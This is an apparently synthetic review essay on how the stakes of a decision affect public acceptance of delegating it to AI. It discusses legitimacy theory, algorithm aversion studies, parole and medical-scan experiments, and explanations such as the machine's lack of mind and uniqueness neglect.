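# How the stakes of a decision shape the legitimacy of delegating it to AI

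## What it means to accept an automated decision as legitimate

Delegating a decision to AI means handing it to an AI system, either wholly or subject to human review. Governments and companies delegate decisions with very different stakes. A city can use a program to choose which potholes its crews repair first. A parole board can use one to estimate how likely each prisoner is to reoffend, then rely on that estimate when deciding whom to release early. The two programs work in much the same way, by calculating scores from records and ranking cases by them, and both will make mistakes. Yet many people who would let a program rank potholes would object to one that decides who leaves prison. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked survey respondents about both cases, and the respondents rated the pothole program as more legitimate.

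The difference has several possible explanations. A crew that fills the wrong pothole can come back next week, but a prisoner held longer because of a wrong score can't get those months back. Prisoners also expect someone to hear them before deciding their case, while people don't expect a hearing about road repairs. People may also believe that a program can measure road damage but cannot judge character, or that no machine should hold power over a person's liberty, however accurate its forecasts are. These reasons call for different remedies, because a more accurate program would satisfy someone who worries about errors but not someone who thinks a human should make the decision.

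### Perceived legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or decision-maker is proper and that everyone, including those who lose, ought to accept it. Research on this belief usually starts from the sociologist Max Weber. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, quote his view that every system of authority, and every willingness to obey, rests on a belief. A government can also rule by threats, but Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, point out that it must then spend heavily on watching and punishing people.

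*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) defines an organisation's legitimacy as a general perception that its actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of the society around it. The paper distinguishes three kinds: pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on self-interest; moral legitimacy, which rests on approval; and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on people taking the organisation or its actions for granted. A driver might accept the pothole program because it sent a crew to her street, because it treats rich and poor districts alike, or because it has never occurred to her that a city could choose which potholes to fix in any other way.

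The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006) defines legitimacy more narrowly, as the property of an authority that leads people to feel they ought to defer to it, and to do so voluntarily. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. For example, a prisoner may think the parole board got his case badly wrong but accept that it had the right to decide it. He grants the board legitimacy in Tyler's sense, while finding little in its decision that is "desirable".

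Tyler's best-known finding is that people accept decisions that go against them more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Tyler considers a procedure fair when it gives people voice (the chance to present their case before the decision), applies rules neutrally and consistently, and treats people with respect. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler (2009) describes interviews that he and Huo held with 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. The residents rated how favourable and how fair the outcome was, how fair the procedure was, and how willing they were to accept the decision. The fairness of the procedure predicted acceptance better than either rating of the outcome, among both white and minority respondents. Tyler also separated willing acceptance from mere compliance. Compliance depended about equally on a fair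 procedure and a favourable outcome, but willing acceptance depended almost entirely on the procedure. MacCoun (2005), reviewing three decades of such research, likewise concluded that citizens care deeply about the process even when they lose, and even when the process they want is slow or costly.

Interviews of this kind leave some doubt about cause, since someone who is content with a ruling may remember the hearing as fairer than it was. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI and Collective Decisions* with a randomised experiment that gave all 181 participants policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Participants assigned to explore a display of other participants' likely positions and recorded experiences saw the decisions as more legitimate than those who did not. Political scientists call this kind of acceptance "losers' consent". A fair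 procedure makes losing easier to accept, but the outcome still matters a good deal. In the two survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents who got the decision they wanted found it much more acceptable than respondents who had wanted something else.

### Trust, fairness, use and entitlement

Researchers often measure something close to perceived legitimacy, such as trust, and treat the two as the same. Trust is a judgement that a person or system is able, well-meaning and honest. In Levi and colleagues' model, a government's trustworthiness and procedural justice both lead people to feel obliged to obey, and this sense of obligation leads them to comply. So people can trust a system without seeing its use as legitimate. A prisoner may trust that a program forecasts reoffending accurately and still deny that the parole board had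 the right to use it on him.

Judging a decision fair is also different from accepting it as legitimate. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) describes four parts of fairness: who gets what, how the decision is made, whether anyone explains it, and whether the system respects privacy and does not use protected data. Someone could agree that a lottery for parole treats every prisoner equally and still think that a parole board has no right to hold one. Willingness to use a system is even less closely related to legitimacy, because it concerns a person's own choice of tool. For example, a driver who follows a navigation app has not agreed that the app's maker may direct traffic.

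Studies measure these concepts loosely enough that the distinctions between them matter in practice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a methodological review of 83 papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers had studied trust in inconsistent ways. Starke and colleagues found the same inconsistency in 39 studies of fairness, 23 of which came from the United States. A result about "trust" or "fairness" is therefore only indirect evidence about legitimacy.

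Unlike all of these, normative legitimacy depends on whether a decision-maker is entitled to decide, whatever people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. They expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because companies often keep the workings secret and calculations look objective. Philosophers disagree about what would create the entitlement, and candidates include consent, public justification and democratic authorisation.

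Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from the right people having taken part in the decision. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process, such as whether it was fair and appropriate. Output legitimacy comes from the decision achieving its aims. Much of the case for delegating decisions to AI concerns output, namely that the program is faster, cheaper or more often right. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient for public agencies, which must also give reasons, let people participate and allow review when they use AI.

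### Stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how much each person stands to gain or lose, how many people it affects, and how permanent the effects are. Permanence depends on whether anyone can detect a mistake and undo the harm. It also matters who bears the harm. A parole program can harm a prisoner by keeping him in prison when he would have stayed out of trouble, or harm a stranger by recommending the release of a man who then attacks them.

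These features can vary independently. A small error in a school funding formula can harm thousands of children slightly, while wrongly refusing a wheelchair harms one patient a great deal. Experiments tend to combine the features into a single score. Before their main survey, Waldman and Martin asked 400 people how far each of five government decisions was "a critical decision affecting someone's life". The average scores were −8 for pothole repair, about 42 for both school funding and police patrols, 67 for health services and 66 for parole. The similar scores for health services and parole do not reflect a difference in permanence, because a state can deliver a wheelchair late but cannot give back time in prison. The wording probably also led people to give more weight to how much a decision affects each person than to how many people it affects, since it refers to one person's life.

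### Whose acceptance

Three kinds of people can accept or reject an automated decision. The person who delegates it, such as the head of a parole board, has reason to ask whether the program does the job better and who will answer for its errors. The decision subject, here the prisoner, may want a human being to hear him out, or he may prefer a program because he expects the board to be prejudiced. A citizen with no case before the board still pays for the system, votes for the people who run it and could be the victim of someone it releases.

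Studies often mix these viewpoints, which explains some apparent contradictions between their findings. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law review article, reports that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about themselves in a range of scenarios, especially where the algorithm had some practical advantage. Those consumers were answering as decision subjects, while Waldman and Martin's respondents were onlookers judging what governments do to other people, so the two groups' answers could differ without either being wrong.

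### How researchers measure acceptance

Most of the experimental evidence comes from vignettes, short invented cases whose details the researcher varies at random. In Waldman and Martin's study, each respondent read thirty. The cases varied the decision, the source of the data and the error rate (from 10% to 50%), and the computer cases also varied the kind of oversight. After each case, respondents used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate". The scale ran from −100 to +100, but respondents could not see the numbers. One group of 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and another of 305 rated the same decisions by humans. Because the details vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one affects the rating. The method's weakness is that respondents lose nothing in an invented case. The respondents were also workers on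 Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the sample was not meant to represent the country.

In a paid choice, participants earn more if they pick the better decision-maker. The sums are usually a few dollars, though, and the participant is normally the person delegating.

Polls can show how common a view is in a whole population, which neither kind of experiment usually does. Levi and colleagues studied willingness to obey the police, the courts and the tax department, using face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples totalling 23,151 people in 18 African countries. A poll question about "AI" in general is harder to interpret, because respondents have to imagine the system for themselves.

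Tyler reports a study of Australian drink-drivers that measured whether they saw the law as legitimate. Over the next two years, police rearrested 3.3% of those who did and 15.6% of those who did not. But compliance alone is a poor guide to belief. Tyler notes that people often obey in front of an officer or a judge and go back to their old conduct afterwards. A lack of complaints is also ambiguous, because people who do not know that a program decided their case cannot complain about the program.

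### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm or, in the strict sense, a preference for the human even when one knows the algorithm performs better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with paid choices. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. Some first made fifteen practice forecasts and saw the results, some watched a statistical model make them, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or the model's, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

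Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the student task and 90–97% more on a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants across the five studies who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among those least likely to bet on it. When only the people who had seen the model do better are counted, the effect is statistically clear in three of the four studies that tested it. Seeing the human forecaster err did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

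Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency in a different set-up. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them a piece of advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound short of the truth, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The measure was weight on advice:

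weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Reliance on advice is scored from 0, for ignoring it, to 1, for adopting it completely. A participant who started at 143 pounds, was advised 163 and moved to 152 would score 9/20, or 0.45. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a person. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

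The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues object that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when its participants mostly chose the model if they had not yet seen either forecaster perform. The aversion appeared after people had watched the model make errors, and Logg's participants in the weight-guessing task saw none. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* also reports a suggestion that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. That could fit a task in which Logg's participants played matchmaker for a stranger, but it is unclear whom they were deciding for when they guessed a weight. In any case, both teams studied people choosing a forecasting aid, and no student's admission depended on the answer, so the question of who was entitled to decide did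 not arise.

Later work has not found a general preference for humans or algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between the two across a range of settings split about evenly. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number shifted towards it, but a significant number did not shift at all.

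## Acceptance as the consequences of a decision grow

The guesses in the forecasting experiments had few consequences. Researchers have used two methods to study how people feel about AI when a decision could make someone lose a job or years of freedom. Some studies compare attitudes to AI across decisions of different importance, such as road repairs and parole. Others describe the same decision to every participant and vary only the stakes.

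Both kinds of study need a human comparison, because people may rate every decision-maker lower when the stakes are high, perhaps because such decisions are harder to get right or because more people dispute them. Higher stakes reduce acceptance of AI in particular only if its ratings fall further than those of humans.

### Five government decisions

Each case in Waldman and Martin's experiment was a few sentences long. In one, a program decided which services, such as a wheelchair or physical therapy, a patient would get under Medicare or Medicaid, the US public health insurance schemes. Respondents read that the state had collected the data for this purpose, that about 10% of the decisions wrongly denied patients care, and that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision. In other cases, the data came from people's online browsing. Some organisations only told citizens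 that a program was making the decision, and some neither told them nor supervised the program. The 599 respondents produced about 18,000 ratings.

The program's average was positive only for potholes, at +1.88. It was −5.47 for police patrols, −7.78 for school funding, −11.27 for health services and −13.49 for parole. The gap between potholes and parole is about 15 points on a 200-point scale.

Waldman and Martin's data support their conclusion that people see AI as less legitimate the more important the decision it makes, but respondents in the other group also rated human decision-makers lower as the decisions became more important. The table compares the two groups. The third and fourth columns come from a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each detail of a case changes the rating when the other details stay the same. Both columns show differences from the rating for decisions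 about potholes.

| Decision | Importance (pre-test) | Fall from potholes, program | Fall from potholes, humans | Program minus humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School funding | 42.3 | −9.59 | −7.29 | −2.30 |
| Police patrols | 42.4 | −7.51 | −2.45 | −5.06 |
| Parole | 66.2 | −13.55 | −9.84 | −3.71 |
| Health services | 66.9 | −13.29 | −12.02 | −1.27 |

The last column is a simple subtraction. For parole it is:

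−13.55 − (−9.84) = −3.71

A program loses 13.55 points when it decides about parole instead of potholes, but humans lose 9.84 points for the same change, so only 3.71 points are a penalty for being a program. For health services the penalty is 1.27 points, which is very small on a 200-point scale. The penalty does not grow steadily with importance, since it averages 3.7 points for the two decisions of middling importance and 2.5 points for the two most important.

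Waldman and Martin ran no significance test on these differences, so some or all of them could be due to chance. For police patrols, the 2.45-point fall for human decision-makers has a p-value of 0.10, which implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the other estimates are about as precise, a difference between two of them would have to exceed roughly 4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the difference for police patrols does.

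The two largest gaps are for police patrols and parole, the two criminal justice decisions. Respondents may have objected more to a program's role in coercion than to its role in important decisions in general, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Respondents did not rate programs lower than humans, either. The program averaged about −7 across all the cases, and the humans averaged −8.72. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because a third of its cases included a human overseer, while none of the human cases mentioned supervision.

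### Errors and oversight in the same experiment

Error rates affected the ratings more than the importance of the decision did. Every ten extra wrong decisions per hundred lowered a program's rating by 10.80 points and human decision-makers' rating by 14.84. The program's average rating was 17.74 when it erred 10% of the time, about zero at 20%, and −25.61 at 50%. Having a program decide about parole instead of potholes therefore lowered its legitimacy rating about as much as 12 or 13 extra errors per hundred decisions.

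Differences in study design may explain why Waldman and Martin found a heavier penalty for humans, while Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm. The participants in Dietvorst's study were betting on forecasters they had just seen make errors, while Waldman and Martin's respondents read a percentage and judged an arrangement they had no part in.

Ten extra errors in a hundred lowered the program's score by 12.07 points for potholes and 11.06 for parole, and the penalties did not differ significantly across the five decisions. Waldman and Martin had expected errors to matter more in the serious decisions, as it seems they should. Respondents seem to have subtracted a fixed amount for importance and a separate amount for errors, without multiplying the two.

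This is some evidence against the idea that people resist AI in serious decisions because its mistakes would do more harm. If that were the main reason, greater accuracy should add more legitimacy in parole than in road repair, but in this experiment it added about the same. The result could also come from haste. Respondents took about ten minutes over thirty cases, or twenty seconds each, and at that speed they may have compared the percentages and hardly pictured the prisoner. The lowest error rate tested was 10%, so the ratings are no guide to how people would judge a program that errs once in a thousand decisions.

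Acceptance also depended on the source of the data and on whether the organisation disclosed and supervised the program. Using browsing data instead of data collected for the purpose lowered acceptance by 8.33 points for a program and 22.76 for humans. Acceptance was about 23 points lower when an organisation neither told citizens about the program nor supervised it than when it told them. Hiring an overseer raised acceptance by another 11 points. The difference between an unannounced, unsupervised program and a supervised one was therefore about 34 points, two and a half times the difference between decisions about potholes and parole.

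Oversight helped most in the decisions where respondents were wariest. Compared with merely telling citizens about the program, hiring an overseer raised the rating by these amounts:

| Decision | Gain from an overseer |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 2.34 (not significant) |
| School funding | 8.68 |
| Health services | 12.72 |
| Police patrols | 16.77 |
| Parole | 18.98 |

Oversight raised a program's legitimacy more in important decisions, although Waldman and Martin had predicted that it would raise it less. When the case included an overseer, the kind of decision no longer made a clear difference to the rating. Supervised programs averaged 8.94 across the five decisions, while human decision-makers working without a program averaged −8.72.

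Respondents read only one sentence about the overseer, and the case stated the same range of error rates with or without one. The gain in acceptance therefore cannot reflect a belief that the overseer had already reduced the stated errors. Respondents may have valued having a person who is accountable for the decision, or they may have assumed that the overseer would correct the errors afterwards. The ratings show that people who reject a program deciding parole by itself often accept one with a human overseer, so their objection to AI in serious decisions is less absolute than ratings of the program alone suggest. The ratings do not measure whether real overseers catch errors.

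### Choosing the less successful expert

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, by Filiz, Judek and colleagues, reports an experiment with 143 students in Wolfsburg, Germany, in November 2020. Each student played a businessperson who offers customers a service and had to choose whether a specialised program or human experts would carry it out. The program succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%, and the students knew both figures. They earned €2 for turning up and another €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans lowered their expected earnings.

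To make the odds believable, the experimenters settled each outcome with playing cards. Students who chose the program drew from ten cards with seven winners, and those who chose the humans drew from ten with six. Students had to answer test questions correctly before taking part.

Only the service differed between students. For the three services that Filiz and colleagues treated as serious, students chose between self-driving cars and drivers, between a program and doctors to read MRI scans, or between a program and lawyers to assess criminal case files. For the three they treated as trivial, students chose who would match couples on a dating site, pick recipes for a meal-box company or forecast the weather.

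They had expected the serious services to bring out more careful thinking, and so more choices of the program. The students did the reverse. In the serious group 49.3% chose the humans, against 29.2% in the trivial group (p = 0.014). Because the program's success rate was ten percentage points higher, the success that each group gave up is easy to work out:

success given up = share choosing the humans × 10 percentage points

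The serious group gave up about 4.9 points of a possible 10, and the trivial group about 2.9. If a hospital's managers chose as the serious group did, they would get about 49 more failed readings per thousand scans than if they always used the program, compared with about 29 more if they chose as the trivial group did. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion" because people turn down the better option most often where failure does the most damage.

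Choosing doctors to read a scan over an algorithm with a higher stated success rate is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and caution about risk cannot justify it. Someone who fears a misread scan has more reason to choose the option that misreads fewer. The student's choice makes sense only if the student did not believe the rates or valued something besides success, such as having a person to hold responsible.

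Students may not have believed the success rates they were given. Taken literally, the instructions described professional drivers who fail on four jobs in ten. A student who knows that drivers nearly always deliver their passengers safely might well have ignored the figure and relied on what she already thought of drivers and self-driving cars. The playing cards guaranteed her odds of winning €4 but could not make the scenario plausible. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that the identical success rates may not have matched students' expectations.

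The students also did not clearly separate the serious decisions from the trivial ones. Before choosing, they rated how serious their own situation was from 0 to 10. MRI scans averaged 9.42, driving 8.88 and criminal files 8.68. Choosing recipes averaged 7.87, much closer to criminal files than to weather forecasts, which averaged 5.52. Filiz and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that ignored the two groups and used each student's own rating. Each extra point of seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the program by about 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 7.3.

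### Why comparing different decisions misleads

Waldman and Martin's five decisions and the six services in Wolfsburg differ in more than their stakes. Reading an MRI scan has more serious consequences than picking a recipe, but it is also more complex, less familiar to most people and more likely to raise moral concerns. If people prefer a doctor to a program for scans but are happy to let a program pick their dinner, any of these differences could be the reason. Because of this confounding, the comparisons cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effects of the other features.

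The problem is severe with only six services, because anything else the three serious ones share could explain the result equally well. For example, drivers, doctors and lawyers all need a licence to work, while matchmakers, recipe developers and weather forecasters generally do not. The 49.3% and 29.2% could therefore reflect a dislike of replacing licensed workers just as easily as a dislike of automating grave decisions.

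Filiz and colleagues tested some rival explanations by trying all ten ways to divide the six services into two groups of three. Grouping the services by how often an ordinary person does the task, or by whether the task needs human skills such as empathy, made no significant difference to students' choices. Grouping them by how far automation had already spread came close to significance (p = 0.056). Grouping them by seriousness separated the choices best. But the ten groupings overlap heavily because they reuse the same six services, and 143 people are too few to tell overlapping explanations apart. The analysis of individual gravity ratings has the same problem, because a student who gave her situation a 10 was usually thinking about a scan, a car or a criminal case.

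Subjectivity is a particularly plausible alternative to stakes as an explanation for people's reluctance to use algorithms. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found across a wide variety of tasks that people trust and use algorithms less when a task seems to depend on opinion or intuition than when it seems to depend on measurable facts. When the researchers made the same task seem more objective, people trusted and used the algorithm more. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their shorter article for managers, explains that consumers often assume algorithms will do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

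A task's subjectivity and its stakes can vary independently. Matching couples is subjective, but a bad match usually does little harm. Reading a scan has a right answer, and a patient's life can depend on it. Parole decisions have high stakes, and many people also see them as judgements of character, so either factor could explain the low ratings for parole programs. If the explanation is subjectivity, a parole board might win acceptance by explaining which measurable facts its program uses, even though the stakes for the prisoner stay the same. The Wolfsburg experiment offers little support for this explanation, since students chose a human no more often for services that needed human skills than for other services, but it was too small to rule the explanation out.

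Comparisons across domains differ even in the direction of the effect. In a 2020 Dutch experiment described in *Application of artificial intelligence* (Klein, Depping and colleagues, 2023), Araujo and colleagues asked people to judge decisions in media, health and justice. Across all cases, people saw decisions by AI as no riskier than the same decisions by human experts. They saw AI as less risky in the high-impact cases and saw no difference in the low-impact cases, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Wolfsburg.

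The disagreement is partly about what "high impact" means. According to Klein and colleagues, "high impact" in the Dutch experiment meant that the algorithm made a far-reaching decision directly, and "low impact" meant that it made a recommendation. The experiment therefore varied the AI's power and the stakes together. Still, people did not object even when the AI acted by itself, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of machines in serious matters.

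Klein and colleagues applied the same distinction to hiring. They asked 221 people in Germany to imagine that a company's software had selected them from a pile of applications. Half read that the software had sent them a contract, and half that it had invited them and two others to an interview. The two groups did not differ significantly in how risky they found the decision (p = 0.112). But all the participants imagined receiving good news, and applicants whom the software had rejected might have seen more risk in its decision. Participants also did not judge a human recruiter for comparison, and all of them read that the system was intelligent, reliable and transparent.

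### Changing the consequences and nothing else

Researchers can avoid confounding by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of the decision. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, after acknowledging that the six services had differed in too many ways. They asked 150 students, again in Wolfsburg, to imagine working in the management of a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. The students could follow an experienced and highly respected management consultant, who was right in 60 cases out of 100, or a specialised program, which was right in 70. The students earned €1 if the decision succeeded.

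Half the students read that a good decision would slightly increase turnover and profit and a bad one would slightly reduce them. The other half read that a good decision would bring significant gains, while a bad one would cut turnover and profit dramatically and threaten the company's existence. In the first group, 13 of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7%) in the second. By the same arithmetic as before, the first group gave up about 1.7 percentage points of success and the second about 3.1.

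The difference is in the direction expected from the six services, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). With groups this small, the true difference could be anything from roughly zero to 27 percentage points. An experiment would need about 320 students, more than twice as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size.

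Filiz and colleagues emphasize the 99 business students, who would know this kind of decision best. Among them, 36.2% chose the consultant when the company's survival was at risk and 11.5% when little was (p = 0.008). In the published counts, the other 51 students leaned the other way. Six of 28 (21%) chose the consultant when the company could fail, and seven of 23 (30%) when little was at risk. These numbers are too small to mean much by themselves, but they make it risky to treat the business students' result as the real one, especially since it is not obvious why knowing about business should reverse a reaction to high stakes.

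Both groups were paid on the same terms, so a student whose imaginary company failed lost one euro, as did a student whose company had a slightly worse year. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to reading about grave consequences. Filiz and colleagues reasoned that paying the groups differently would be pointless when each student sees only one version, and they suggest a future experiment in which everyone faces both decisions and can earn more in the serious one. Larger rewards could weaken the preference for the consultant by making students think harder about the odds, or strengthen it by making them more anxious.

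Even when the company's survival was at stake, 69% of the students chose the program. In the earlier experiment, half of those dealing with scans, cars and criminal files did too. Higher stakes changed the choices of a minority in these experiments, and roughly half or more of the participants still chose the better performer.

A larger experiment kept the task fixed and found no special penalty for algorithms. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) recruited 880 people from Britain, Ireland and the United States and analysed the answers of the 709 who passed its checks. Everyone read that either a person or an algorithm had wrongly turned John down for a job or a mortgage, and that the mistake hurt him either a little or a lot. A pretest had confirmed that readers saw the two levels of harm as different in severity.

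Participants found the mistake less acceptable when an algorithm had made it (an average of 2.59 out of 5) than when a human had (2.81). They also found it slightly less acceptable when John suffered more (p = 0.043), but his extra suffering did not count significantly more against the algorithm than against the human (p = 0.525). The same was true of participants' anger and distress, and of how much they blamed the decision-maker, forgave it or held it accountable. Waldman and Martin did not test this comparison, but the small differences in their data fit the same conclusion, that serious consequences make people stricter with humans and algorithms alike.

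Renier and colleagues found only one difference between reactions to humans and to algorithms that depended on the severity of the error. Participants were keener for the human recruiter or loan officer to get more training after a mild error than after a severe one, while their wish to improve the algorithm was equally strong in both cases. The other differences were large and did not depend on severity. Participants blamed the human more than the algorithm (3.81 against 3.38) but were much more willing to stop using the algorithm than to fire the human (3.38 against 2.44).

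The results of Renier and colleagues and of the company experiment can both be right. Participants judged John's mistake after it had happened, while the students in Wolfsburg chose an adviser before the outcome was known. High stakes may make people prefer a human beforehand without making them less forgiving of a machine afterwards. The two measurements also differ in sensitivity, since a choice forces people to pick one side, while a rating scale lets them give both nearly the same mark.

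The largest of these experiments, reported in *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), surveyed 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. It took place in the summer of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites using data that included local acceptance of turbines. In the other, a council of citizens proposed them. Public officials gave the final approval in both. To emphasize the national stakes, the experiment also showed half the respondents a statement by Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, who described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict and renewable power as the way to be secure.

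Lünich and colleagues found that the security message did not measurably change how respondents compared a process in which AI proposed the sites with one in which it did not. An effect in either direction was plausible, because people who feel threatened may accept whatever promises to work fast, including AI, or may insist more firmly that someone they can hold responsible makes the decision. Respondents thought that citizens had less influence when the AI proposed the sites, by about 0.23 points on a five-point scale, but they judged the two processes equally fair and appropriate and accepted the resulting decision about equally. For acceptance of the decision, the margin of error excludes the message having changed the comparison by more than about a quarter of a point in either direction, so the sample was large enough to detect a sizeable effect.

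The message may have been too weak to produce an effect. Respondents who had not read it already rated the role of national security in the decision at about 2.8 out of 5, because the energy crisis was in the news every day. The message raised that to about 3.4. Respondents also never judged an AI that acted alone, and Waldman and Martin's results suggest that human approval removes much of the objection to AI in serious decisions. The comparison also involved more than AI, because a citizens' council gives people an unusually visible part in the decision. A council might have kept its advantage in influence even over an ordinary planning office.

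The experiments that hold the task fixed cover a narrower range of stakes than the comparisons between domains. Their worst outcomes were a failed company, a lost job or mortgage, and an insecure energy supply. No wrong decision in them could send someone to prison or kill a patient. After the first Wolfsburg experiment, Filiz and colleagues proposed a test that would cover a wider range of stakes by comparing MRI scans for a life-threatening disease with scans for a milder one. Only the danger to the patient would change, while the doctor, the program and the kind of image would stay the same.

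## Why people object to machines in serious decisions, and when they prefer them

When researchers make the consequences of a decision more serious and change nothing else, acceptance of AI falls a little or not at all. Something other than the stakes must therefore explain much of the objection to machines in decisions like parole or surgery. Psychologists have proposed several beliefs that could explain it. If one of them does, changing that belief should change how readily people accept the machine.

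### The belief that machines lack a mind

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray argue that people want moral decisions made by someone who can think and feel. They divide the mind into agency (the capacity to reason, plan and act on intentions) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion). In one experiment, 240 people read that either a state committee or a supercomputer decides who gets parole. They rated the decision-maker's agency and experience and then, from 1 to 5, how permissible its role was. The computer scored 1.80 for permissibility and the committee 3.42. The computer also scored lower for agency (2.73 against 3.88) and much lower for experience (1.20 against 3.70).

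Bigman and Gray then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference a third factor explains. By their figures, agency explained about half of the gap in permissibility and experience about a tenth, with 40% unexplained. People seem to have minded the computer's inability to think more than its inability to feel. The inability to feel mattered more in an experiment about a failed operation and in three about drone strikes. Participants in most of these four experiments had read that the machine totally lacked compassion, but feeling still mattered slightly more than thinking in a drone experiment that left this out.

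Mediation analysis is weak evidence of cause, because someone who dislikes the idea of a parole computer may mark it down on every question. A better test is to change how much mind people see in the machine. Bigman and Gray played 240 people a recording of HealthComp, a system that would decide whether a child should have a risky spinal operation. Some heard a flat voice deny having emotions, and others heard an expressive voice claim to have them. The expressive version raised the rating for capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but permissibility hardly moved (2.29 to 2.43, not significant). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings is unnerving, which could have cancelled the benefit. The test was also weak, because people saw very little feeling even in the expressive version. The results fit the theory better when the decision-maker was human. Participants found it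 more permissible for an army officer to decide on a drone strike when he had a high capacity for thought (3.27 against 2.71) or for feeling (3.24 against 2.76).

People might also object because they expect machines to decide badly. Bigman and Gray tested this by telling participants how the child's operation ended. When the child died, the machine scored 1.91 and a doctor 2.81. In a separate experiment, where the child recovered fully, the scores were 2.71 and 3.43. Most of the gap therefore remained after a good result, although one successful operation is weak evidence of how well a machine usually decides.

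Many people chose the machine when they could see that its record was better than the doctor's. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose HealthComp over the doctor, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. If people thought a moral decision strictly required a mind, a higher success rate should not have persuaded so many of them. They seem to treat the missing mind as a drawback to weigh against accuracy. The comparison mattered, because a higher success rate made no significant difference when each participant rated only one decision-maker.

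The design of the parole experiment also favoured the committee. Its members were legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while CompNet was a general government computer for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". Participants also read that victims' emotional testimony was important to parole. They could conclude that CompNet was the wrong tool without holding any general view about machines and morality. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not compare moral decisions with non-moral ones. If people objected just as much to a machine making equally difficult decisions with no moral content, the theory would lose most of its support.

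### The fear that a machine will overlook what is unusual

A patient may accept that a program diagnoses most people well and still doubt that it will diagnose her well. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this concern "uniqueness neglect", the belief that AI is less able than a human to take account of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. They found that people who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant to medical AI. The concern no longer led to resistance when the researchers presented the care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

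These results are better evidence than a mediation analysis, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the resistance changed too. The result for other patients is especially informative because it helps distinguish a worry about one's own peculiarities from a general distrust of medical AI, which should also apply to a stranger's treatment.

Participants preferred a human doctor when the doctor and the AI had equal records, but critics pointed out that they clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and colleagues agreed that people do not always reject medical AI. They described resistance as one factor that people weigh alongside others, such as cost and performance.

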